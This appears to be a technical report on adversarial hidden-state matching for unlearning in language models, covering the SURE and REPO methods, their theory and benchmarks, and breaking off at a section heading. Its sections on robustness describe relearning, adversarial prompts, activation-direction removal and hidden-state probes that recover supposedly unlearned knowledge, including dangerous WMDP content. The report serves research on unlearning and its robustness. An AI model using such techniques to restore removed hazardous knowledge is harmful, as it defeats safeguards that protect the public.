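# Adversarial hidden-state matching for unlearning in large language models

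## What unlearning asks for, and why some methods act on hidden states

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that certain data or behaviour no longer shapes its output, without retraining the model from scratch. Requests for unlearning in large language models come from people who invoke a legal right to erasure, publishers in copyright disputes, and developers who want a model to stop producing toxic text or advice on weapons.

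Many unlearning methods for language models train the model to make unwanted text a less probable output. Others, including adversarial hidden-state matching, act on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes on the way to an output. In adversarial hidden-state matching, a small classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish hidden states on text to forget from hidden states on text to keep, while the model learns to produce hidden states that the discriminator can't tell apart. Researchers have tried this in only a few papers, on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

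### The retrained model as the target

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset $D$ with a training algorithm $A$, and later has to remove part of the data, called the forget set $D_f$. The rest is the retain set $D_r$. The most direct solution is to train a new model on $D_r$ alone. This retrained model, which some papers call the oracle, is the standard for success because it was never trained on the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request takes far too much compute, so an unlearning algorithm $U$ instead modifies the existing weights. The result is meant to be close to the retrained model, using a small fraction of the compute.

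"Close" needs a definition. Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights and the order of the data, so $A(D_r)$ is really a distribution over possible models. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning as equality between that distribution and the distribution of unlearned models, and they point out that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not amount to this. A looser standard comes from differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much any one record can affect a result. In the form that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work, it requires for every set $R$ of possible models that

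$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two probabilities exchanged, where $U$ stands for the unlearned model. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ the two distributions coincide.

Under either definition, an unlearned model that gets every question about the forget set wrong has overshot, because a retrained model can answer some of them correctly by generalising from the data that remain. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make this point in *Position* using ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero, while the retrained model may well score above zero.

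Almost nobody optimises these definitions directly. The usual method minimises a sum of two losses over the weights $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model loses the forget content, the retain loss $L_r$ rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two common choices for $L_r$: the ordinary training loss on retain text, and an anchoring loss that penalizes departures from the original model's output distribution on that text. The formula does not include the retrained model, so a low value of $L$ does not by itself show that the unlearned model is close to the retrained one.

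### Two aims under one name

Unlearning can aim to undo the influence of particular examples, such as one person's records, or to remove a whole behaviour, such as toxicity. A developer who removes toxicity has a few thousand toxic examples at most, but also wants to prevent toxic sentences that appear in no list. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) separated the removal of data influence from the removal of capabilities, and Triantafillou and colleagues later defined each aim formally. Let $D$ be the training set, $S$ the forget set, and $S^{\text{full}}$ the set of all training examples that show the behaviour. The reference model for the first aim is trained on $D \setminus S$, and the reference model for the second is trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$.

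They illustrate this with a training set of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. The forget set holds two circles and one star. A model trained without those three still classifies the two circles correctly, because it has seen many other circles, but it gets the star wrong. If the aim is to remove circles and stars altogether, the reference model has seen neither shape, and in the illustration it misclassifies all of them. The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, but a forget set can never contain every example of something like toxicity.

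If the forget set holds only examples that the model would have handled well anyway, undoing their influence may require no change to the model, while removing the behaviour requires a large one. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms built to undo the influence of examples failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted ones. Testing whether particular texts were in the training data suits the removal of examples, but it reveals little about a behaviour, because a model can show no trace of the forget set and still have learned the same thing from other text.

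Yoon and colleagues would rather not call the removal of behaviour "unlearning" because, they argue, what must be removed depends on a policy rather than a dataset. For example, a model that must not help with bombs may or may not have to lose the relevant chemistry. They would reserve the word for deleting specified data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of behaviour. This report uses "unlearning" for both aims, since both appear in the papers on hidden-state matching.

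Language models pose a further difficulty because developers seldom know which documents gave rise to a behaviour, and the forget set may never have been in the training data. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) pairs each prompt with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation, and its method, REPO, uses the toxic continuations as the forget set. The paper compares the unlearned model with the model before unlearning, not with a retrained one. The term "forget set" therefore has to cover examples that merely show the behaviour as well as examples that caused it.

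### From a token to a probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the usual architecture, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using the earlier tokens. The vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$. LLaMA2-7B, often used in this research, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

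After the last layer, the output head converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In a standard transformer this is a single linear map,

$$z_t = W h_t + b,$$

in which $W$ has one row per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

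Training can thus make an unwanted token improbable in two ways. It can change the earlier layers so that the hidden state no longer carries the information needed to predict the token, or it can change how the later layers and the head convert the hidden state into logits. Someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell which happened.

### Methods that serve as comparisons

Three of the standard baselines work on output probabilities. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards: it raises the prediction loss on the forget set, and since that loss has no upper limit, nothing in the formula brings the process to a halt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one, with a reference model as the baseline. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO, which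 drops the preferred response from DPO and treats the forget text as the dispreferred one. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the NPO loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability of text $x$ under the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ its probability under the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Once the forget text has become much less probable than it was, the loss flattens out near zero and the push weakens, which gradient ascent lacks.

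Two other baselines act on hidden states, but neither trains a discriminator. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the hidden states of forget text towards a random vector while trying to preserve performance on retain text. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe circuit breakers as cutting the internal pathways that lead to harmful output.

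### Benchmarks and robustness tests

Four benchmarks supply most of the results in later sections.

- TOFU consists of questions about invented people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some.
- *MUSE* (2024) uses news articles and books, and scores both word-for-word reproduction and answers to questions about the text. GPT-4 wrote the questions under an instruction that common knowledge alone must not be enough to answer them.
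- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security that stand in for dangerous knowledge.
- RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of prompts for a model to continue. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues score the continuations with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic.

TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model and are suited to testing the removal of training examples. WMDP and RealToxicityPrompts test for knowledge or behaviour that can't be traced to a known subset of the training data. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers leave out the retrained model even when they use TOFU, and count any failure to reproduce the right answer as success.

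A low benchmark score doesn't show how hard it would be to recover the content. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). That paper and the REPO paper together use five kinds of test.

| Test | What the tester has access to | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | The weights, and a small amount of text for fine-tuning | How much of the removed behaviour returns after brief fine-tuning |
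| Adversarial prompts | The prompt; also gradients or hidden states if a program optimises the prompt | How much removed content or behaviour the prompt brings out |
| Removal of an activation direction | Hidden states of the original and the unlearned model, and the means to edit them as the model runs | How much of the behaviour returns without the shift that unlearning introduced |
| Repeated sampling (leak@k) | Many randomly sampled answers to one question | How much removed content appears within *k* answers |
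| Membership inference | The probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a text | Whether they indicate that the text was in the training data |

The five tests represent attackers with very different levels of access. Anyone who can query a model can sample its answers repeatedly, but relearning requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. All five tests are realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download.

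### An answer that the output hides

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress its effects, and they review findings that many methods aimed at removal behave like suppression. Some of the evidence comes from relearning experiments. Xiao and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the forget set. Accuracy on the other fifth, chosen to share as little information as possible with the fine-tuning text, returned to 54.6%, which is hard to explain if RMU had removed the knowledge.

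Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such knowledge with a probe, which is a classifier or decoder trained on hidden states to find out what can be read from them. One question in the news part of MUSE is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The correct answer, according to Sir Elton, is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, LLaMA2-7B output 2004, which counts as forgetting in an output test. But a decoder on the hidden states of layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. With two variants of NPO, the model also output the wrong year, while the decoder still produced 2005 from layer 28.

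The protocol trains the decoder on 80% of the forget questions and tests it on the rest, so the decoder had not simply memorised the answer. But this is only one question, and a year is easy to guess by luck. Even NPO's wrong answer was only one year off. The example also lacks a control decoder on a retrained model, which would show how often the right year turns up when the hidden states hold nothing about the party. The case for hidden leakage rests more on the layer-by-layer study of three benchmarks.

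A loss on the model's outputs sends gradients to every layer, but it can fall little further once the model's own head stops producing the forget text, even if a different decoder could still recover that text from earlier layers. Some methods therefore apply part of the loss to the hidden states themselves. This requires a target for the hidden states, and RMU uses an arbitrary one, a random vector. Adversarial matching takes its target from the retain text. It aims to make the hidden states on forget text indistinguishable from those the model already produces on text it is supposed to keep.

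## The game between model and discriminator, and its first use for unlearning

Training a network against a discriminator began as a way to generate images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) paired a generator, which turns random noise into samples such as handwritten digits, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. The discriminator learns from labelled examples of real and generated samples. The generator uses the discriminator's gradient to produce samples with a higher estimated probability of being real, so nobody has to specify what makes a digit look real.

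In adversarial hidden-state matching, the discriminator classifies hidden states instead of images. This version of the game comes from research on domain adaptation, and unlearning methods use it almost unchanged.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain adaptation aims to make classifiers work on a different kind of data from the kind they learned on. For example, a developer might have book reviews labelled positive or negative and want to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the adversarial method, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended it and derived it from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from corrections for sample size, the theorem bounds a classifier's error on the new domain by the sum of its error on the labelled domain,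 a divergence between the two domains, and a term that is small only if some single classifier does well on both.

The divergence depends on how well a classifier can tell the domains apart. Training such a classifier and measuring its error rate $\varepsilon$ on fresh examples gives the estimate $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. A network can lower this estimate by changing its hidden states, so Ganin and colleagues trained a network to do this. Their network has a feature extractor that turns an input into a hidden state, a label predictor that turns the hidden state into a class, and a domain classifier, which is the discriminator.

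The first test was a toy problem with two interleaved crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target domain had the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden neurons classified the original points accurately but misclassified some of the rotated ones, while the adversarially trained network classified both sets correctly.

The theorem is about accuracy on a new domain and gives no guarantee about forgetting, so making hidden states indistinguishable for unlearning requires a separate justification.

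### One update, step by step

This kind of unlearning method uses three groups of examples: forget examples, comparison examples that the forget examples should come to resemble, and retain examples. In some methods, the retain examples also serve as the comparison examples. Let $\theta_f$ be the weights of the layers that produce the hidden state, $\theta_y$ those of the output head, and $\theta_d$ those of the discriminator. One update runs as follows.

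1. In the forward pass, the layers with weights $\theta_f$ turn each example into a hidden state $h$.
2. The discriminator turns each forget or comparison hidden state into a number $q$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the state came from the forget set. Its loss $L_d$ is $-\log q$ for a forget example and $-\log(1-q)$ for a comparison example.
3. The output head turns the retain hidden states into predictions, which give the retain loss $L_r$. For an image classifier, this is the ordinary training loss on the correct labels.
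4. In the backward pass, the gradient of $L_d$ reaches the discriminator's weights with its normal sign, so the discriminator improves. On the way to the earlier layers it passes through the gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign, so those layers change in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.
5. The gradient of $L_r$ reaches the output head and the earlier layers with its normal sign.

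With learning rate $\mu$ and a weight $\lambda$ on the discriminator's loss, the updates of Ganin and colleagues are

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

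This differs from ordinary training on two tasks only in the minus sign in front of $\lambda$ in the first update. With a plus sign, the layers would help the discriminator, and the two sets of hidden states would move further apart. The reversal layer has no weights, so standard software can compute the gradients for both the model and the discriminator in a single backward pass. The output head gets no gradient from the discriminator.

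Suppose, for example, that a hidden state is a single number $h$ and that the discriminator computes $q = \sigma(2h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A forget example sits at $h = 1$ and a comparison example at $h = -1$. For the forget example, $q$ is 0.88, the loss is 0.13, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is $-0.24$. Ordinary gradient descent would raise $h$ and make the example easier to identify, but with the gradient reversed, descent lowers $h$. By symmetry, the comparison example moves up by the same amount, so the two hidden states move closer together.

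### What the discriminator's loss measures

Let $p_f(h)$ be the distribution of hidden states on forget examples and $p_r(h)$ the distribution on retain examples, or on whatever set serves as the comparison. A discriminator $D(h)$ gives the probability that $h$ came from the forget set. If each set has a weight of one half, as in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks, the average cross-entropy is

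$$L(D) = -\tfrac12 \int \big[\,p_f(h)\log D(h) + p_r(h)\log(1-D(h))\,\big]\,dh.$$

Assume for now that the discriminator can take any value at any $h$. Then each point allows a separate minimisation. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(h)$ to zero gives $p_f/D = p_r/(1-D)$, and hence the best discriminator

$$D^*(h) = \frac{p_f(h)}{p_f(h)+p_r(h)}.$$

Write $m = (p_f + p_r)/2$ for the average of the two distributions, so that $D^* = p_f/2m$ and $1-D^* = p_r/2m$. Putting these into the loss, and taking the factor 2 out of each logarithm, gives

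$$L(D^*) = \log 2 - \tfrac12\int p_f \log\frac{p_f}{m}\,dh - \tfrac12\int p_r\log\frac{p_r}{m}\,dh = \log 2 - \mathrm{JSD}(p_f, p_r).$$

The two integrals are Kullback–Leibler divergences from the average distribution, and half their sum is by definition the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The JSD is zero only when $p_f$ and $p_r$ are equal. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the same result for generated images. Their expression is $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ because their discriminator maximises a sum of log-probabilities instead of minimising their negative average.

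Now suppose that hidden states can fall into only two cells. Forget examples land in the first cell 80% of the time and in the second 20% of the time, and for retain examples the shares are the other way round. The best discriminator outputs 0.8 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second. Its average loss on forget examples is

$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 = 0.500,$$

and by symmetry the loss on retain examples is the same. Since $\log 2$ is 0.693, the divergence is 0.193 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model made the two distributions equal, the best discriminator would output one half in both cells, its loss would rise to 0.693 and the divergence would be zero.

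This gives unlearning an objective, which the theorem on domain adaptation does not provide. When the discriminator is optimal, raising its loss is the same as lowering the divergence between forget and comparison hidden states. Any other discriminator has a higher loss, so $\log 2$ minus its loss is only a lower bound on the divergence. A small network may miss a difference that a larger one would detect.

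### Why training can overshoot

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every change to the generator, and if the generator's distribution itself can change freely in small steps. Training satisfies neither condition. Fully optimizing the discriminator each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so they alternated between a few discriminator steps (one, in their experiments) and one generator step. The generator therefore trains against a discriminator that is slightly out of date.

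In the two-cell example, if the discriminator stays fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 and the model makes the two distributions equal, the discriminator's loss rises from 0.500 to 0.916. If the model instead swaps them, so that 80% of the forget states land in the second cell and 80% of the retain states in the first, the loss rises to 1.332. The model gains more from swapping the distributions than from matching them because the swap makes the fixed discriminator confidently wrong about most states. But the divergence is still 0.193, and reversing the discriminator's two outputs returns its loss to 0.500. A discriminator loss above 0.693 is a warning sign, since a constant output of one half would give a lower loss.

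Gradient reversal also pushes harder as a hidden state crosses to the wrong side. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) compared gradient reversal with two other losses for the model. One trains the model with inverted labels, as if forget examples were comparison examples. The other, a "confusion" loss from earlier work, is lowest when the discriminator outputs one half. The table gives the push on a forget example towards the comparison side under each loss, for the discriminator $q = \sigma(2h)$ from above.

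| Position of the forget example | Gradient reversal | Inverted labels | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 1$ (forget side) | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| $h = 0$ (midpoint) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $h = -1$ (comparison side) | 1.76 | 0.24 | −0.76 |

Gradient reversal pushes the model least when it needs to change most. Early in training, the discriminator quickly becomes confident and the gradient nearly vanishes, as Goodfellow and colleagues and Tzeng and colleagues point out. At the midpoint, where the example should stop, the push is four times as strong as at the start. Inverted labels give a strong gradient early on, but they also keep pushing the example at the midpoint. Tzeng and colleagues consider them suitable when one distribution stays fixed, as real images do. When both distributions move, they expect oscillation, because the discriminator can respond to a successful model by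 flipping the sign of its predictions. Only the confusion loss stops pushing at the midpoint and pushes the example back if it goes past.

### Oscillation and its remedies

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two numbers. All real data sit at 0, the generator places all its samples at $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope $\psi$. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$. While the generator is away from 0, the slope keeps growing, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. The slope then shrinks and changes sign, and the process repeats from the other side. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever. If both numbers are updated simultaneously in finite steps, the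 pair moves further out at every step, whatever the learning rate. If they are updated alternately, the pair settles into a stable cycle.

Gradient reversal in a single backward pass corresponds to the simultaneous case, but such training does not necessarily diverge. Earlier work had proved local convergence for smooth distributions under certain conditions, and Mescheder and colleagues traced the failure to converge to data that occupy only a thin part of the space. The hidden states of a hundred forget images are a hundred points, so they seem closer to that example than to a smooth density.

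Their remedy is a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, which keeps its slope small near the data and makes training converge when it starts near the equilibrium. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats the analysis for a newer loss and shows that training again circles the equilibrium unless the penalty is added, in which case it converges locally.

In *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022), Acuna, Law and colleagues analysed the feature extractor, label predictor and discriminator as three players with separate costs. They showed that gradient descent with a reversal layer is guaranteed to converge to a local equilibrium only if the learning rate stays below a certain bound. They replaced plain gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient at several points before each step. On domain adaptation tasks, this raised performance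 by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) used a simpler change, alternating updates with inverted labels, which made training more stable than gradient reversal in some initial experiments.

### Unseen data as the target

The choice of comparison set depends on what unlearning should hide. Models tend to be more confident on examples they have trained on than on unseen ones, and an attacker can use this difference to test whether an example was in the training set. *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) defines a model as having membership privacy if nobody can distinguish its predictions on its training set from its predictions on other data from the same distribution.

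The classifier and an attack model trained against each other during ordinary training, before any request for deletion. The attack model learned to separate training examples from a reference set that the classifier had never trained on, and the classifier learned to predict labels while making the attack fail. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, this reduced attack accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6%, where 50% is guessing, and lowered classification accuracy by 3.6%. The classification loss is essential because without it the classifier could achieve perfect privacy by ignoring its input, which would make it useless.

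*Machine unlearning via GAN* (Chen, Huang and Wang, 2021) used a discriminator to delete data from a trained classifier. The method kept a frozen copy of the original model and recorded its class probabilities on unseen data. It then trained a second copy until the discriminator could no longer tell that copy's probabilities on the forget set from the recorded ones, while an additional loss on a small part of the retain set preserved accuracy. Each list of probabilities was sorted by size before the comparison, which let the method lower the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. Without sorting, a forget image with probabilities (0.91, 0.09) might be pulled towards (0.43, 0.57), which would lower the model's confidence but also put the image in the wrong class.

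*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced SURE, a method that compares hidden states instead of the outputs that Chen and colleagues compared. Its discriminator separates hidden states on forget images from those on validation images that the model never trained on. The discriminator doesn't use the retain images.

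The method matches hidden states on forget images to those on validation images because a model retrained without the forget images should have similar hidden states on both. Hidden states on retain images may carry traces of training on those images, so matching to them would preserve the signal that an attacker looks for.

### SURE's objective

SURE starts from the trained classifier and adds a discriminator with random initial weights. In the main experiments the feature extractor is the body of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the output head is its last layer, and the discriminator is a network with two layers. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state for image $x$, $R$ the gradient reversal layer and $D_{\text{val}}$ a validation set of the same size as the forget set $D_f$. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues run backpropagation on the sum of two objectives:

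$$O_1 = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} L_y(x,y), \qquad O_2 = \frac{\lambda}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f\cup D_{\text{val}}} L_d\big(R(h(x)),\, d(x)\big).$$

Here $L_y$ is the ordinary classification loss, and the label $d(x)$ is 1 for a forget image and 0 for a validation image. The validation images need no class labels. Without the reversal layer, the same procedure becomes the search for a saddle point of

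$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = O_1(\theta_f,\theta_y) - O_2(\theta_f,\theta_d),$$

where the classifier's weights $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ minimise $E$ and the discriminator's weights $\theta_d$ maximise it. At a saddle point, neither side can gain by changing only its own weights.

The second objective contains two averages, one over forget images and one over validation images, so it equals $2\lambda$ times the average cross-entropy derived above. With the best possible discriminator, the classifier therefore minimises

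$$O_1 + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_f, p_{\text{val}}) - 2\lambda\log 2,$$

where $p_{\text{val}}$ is the distribution of hidden states on validation images and the last term is a constant. The retrained model enters only through the argument that it would treat forget images like unseen ones.

### Accuracy compared with a retrained model

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They removed random images from all classes, part of one class, or a whole class, and focused on the second case. Each result is the average of five runs with different forget sets, all starting from the same original model, so the spread between runs doesn't include variation between original models. They tuned every method separately with an automated search.

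The strongest competitors were L1Sparse and SCRUB. L1Sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero. SCRUB trains the model to agree with the original model on retain images and disagree with it on forget images. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method's accuracy and the retrained model's. The first number is from the best epoch (one pass over the training data), and the second is the average over the best five epochs.

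| Accuracy gap on | SURE | L1Sparse | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget images | 1.0 / 2.5 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 3.9 |
| Retain images | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 2.15 | 1.50 / 1.33 |
| Test images | 0.34 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 1.48 | 1.26 / 1.02 |
| Test images of the affected class | 0.84 / 2.41 | 2.04 / 2.53 | 1.68 / 2.24 |

At the best epoch, SURE is closest to the retrained model on everything except retain images, where L1Sparse almost matches the retrained model. That advantage disappears in the average over five epochs. SURE's lead over L1Sparse on forget images also shrinks, from 2 points to half a point, well within the spread between runs. The comparison with SCRUB is uncertain even at the best epoch, because SCRUB's gap of 2.0 has a spread of 2.5. The forget sets are small, with 100 images in the main partial-class experiment, so one point there is one image.

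The change from one epoch to several could come from the oscillation that theory predicts, especially since SURE's objective has no gradient penalty. But L1Sparse has no discriminator and its retain accuracy varies more, so the numbers don't establish a cause. SURE did outperform SCRUB and L1Sparse on smaller forget sets. With settings tuned for 500 forget images, all three performed about equally well at that size, but SURE was ahead at 100 images and further ahead at 10.

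### Membership tests on hidden states

A model computes its loss on an example from the hidden state and the label. Anyone who knows the label can therefore learn at least as much about membership from the hidden state as from the loss. So Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues gave the attacker access to hidden states, which anyone who downloads the weights would have.

The attacks used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by the labels of the closest hidden states. In one test, the classifier was trained to tell forget images from test images. In the other, it was trained to tell training images from test images and then classified the forget images. The goal was to match the attack's result on the retrained model, not to bring the attack's accuracy to zero. With 10 forget images from one class, SURE came closest to the retrained model in both tests.

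This supports the central claim, since the attacker trained a new classifier and did not reuse SURE's discriminator. But the test is coarse, with only 10 forget images in each run. The nearest-neighbour rule also gives every dimension of the hidden state equal weight, so it could miss a faint but consistent trace that a trained probe would detect. When the forget images came from all classes, attacks on the model's outputs distinguished the methods even less, doing about equally well on every method and on the retrained model.

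The same experiment measured the distance between each unlearned model's weights and those of the retrained model. The team aligned the neurons first, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Methods with closer weights tended to have smaller overall gaps. L1Sparse was the closest in weights, followed by SURE. The correlation is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only about ten methods and one of the five measures in the overall gap is itself a test on hidden states.

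*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) criticises unlearning research for judging success mainly by outputs and for using datasets as small as CIFAR-10. It proposes comparing the unlearned model's features with those of a retrained model on ImageNet-1K. SURE includes feature comparisons, but its experiments are still small in scale. The largest additional tests used Tiny ImageNet and a small vision transformer. On the transformer, SURE beat L1Sparse on four measures and lost on three when removing images from one class.

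### Scrambled and mislabelled images

Ordinary forget images are a weak test of memorisation, because a model that never saw them still classifies most of them correctly. Another experiment therefore included 50 "canaries", images scrambled beyond recognition, among its 1,000 forget images. Nothing in the remaining data helps a network classify a scrambled image, so it can only memorise the label. After unlearning, SURE came closer than any other method to the retrained model's accuracy, both on the canaries and on ordinary forget, retain and test images. This result is better than one would expect from the method's rationale, since ordinary validation images don't share the distribution of scrambled ones.

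SURE had no such advantage when the aim was to correct the effects of mislabelled training data. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues swapped the labels of 1% of the training images in two classes, trained a model on them, and used the mislabelled images as the forget set. A successful method should restore the correct labels. SURE and L1Sparse both left an error of 12.25% on the forget set, against 10.5% for SCRUB. L1Sparse equalled or slightly beat SURE on all seven measures, so the discriminator gave no benefit here over a simple penalty on the weights.

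### More updates, and discriminators for each class

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues acknowledge that SURE needs more updates than other methods, especially when the forget images come from all classes, where L1Sparse was faster. They suggest a class-conditional discriminator, which would compare forget and validation images within each class but would require training and storing several discriminators.

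Such a discriminator would also make the match stricter. A single discriminator compares only the overall mixtures of hidden states. These can match even if forget images of cats land where validation images of dogs lie, provided that other forget images fill the region left empty. In SURE, only the classification loss discourages this, and it applies only to retain images.

Removing a behaviour requires a different target. A language model that produces toxic text also does so on unseen toxic prompts, so matching one set of toxic examples to another would leave the toxicity in place. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues later applied the game to language models with REPO. They used non-toxic continuations of the same prompts as the target instead of unseen examples of the same kind, and included a SURE-style objective on GPT-2 small among their comparisons.

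## Matching toxic to benign text token by token: REPO

An image classifier computes one final hidden state per image and predicts from that vector alone, so SURE's discriminator could classify each image once. In a language model, every token has its own hidden state and its own prediction. Most words in a toxic sentence are harmless, and all the offence may come from one or two. For REPO, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues therefore had the discriminator classify every token's hidden state separately.

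Averaging the hidden states of a text into one vector would be simpler, but the averages can match even when the individual tokens don't. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state tracks toxicity. A ten-token continuation has an insult at 10 and nine harmless words at 0, while all benign tokens are at 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so a discriminator that receives only the average can distinguish the texts, but it passes the same gradient back to all ten states. If all ten move down by 1, the averages match, although the insult is still at 9 and the harmless words have moved to -1. A discriminator applied to each token would still detect the insult, because no benign token has a state like it.

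### Pairs of toxic and benign text

REPO's training data come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. The data contain 24,576 prompts from Wikipedia articles, each with a benign and a toxic continuation. GPT-2 generated the benign continuations with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. REPO uses the benign continuations as the retain set and the toxic ones as the forget set.

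To produce the toxic text, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe on a collection of 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe reads the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, $W_{\text{toxic}}$. A technique called PPLM (plug and play language models) then used the probe to steer GPT-2. As the model writes, PPLM computes which change in its activations would raise the probe's estimate that the text is toxic, and shifts the activations that way. The aim is to sample a continuation $y$ with the attribute $a$ according to

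$$p(y \mid a) \propto p(y)\,p(a \mid y),$$

so that the text is both plausible to the model and toxic to the probe.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that such pairs hold topic and length roughly constant, which leaves toxicity for the discriminator to learn. But the toxic and benign texts also differ in how GPT-2 generated them. For the toxic text, PPLM altered the model's activations and sampled from the ten most probable tokens. For the benign text, greedy decoding always took the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive, predictable text. A discriminator could therefore separate some of the pairs by style alone. Sampling the benign text in the same way as the toxic text would have removed this difference. Style probably doesn't fully explain REPO's results, since the method also lowers toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts were not generated with PPLM.

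### The two losses

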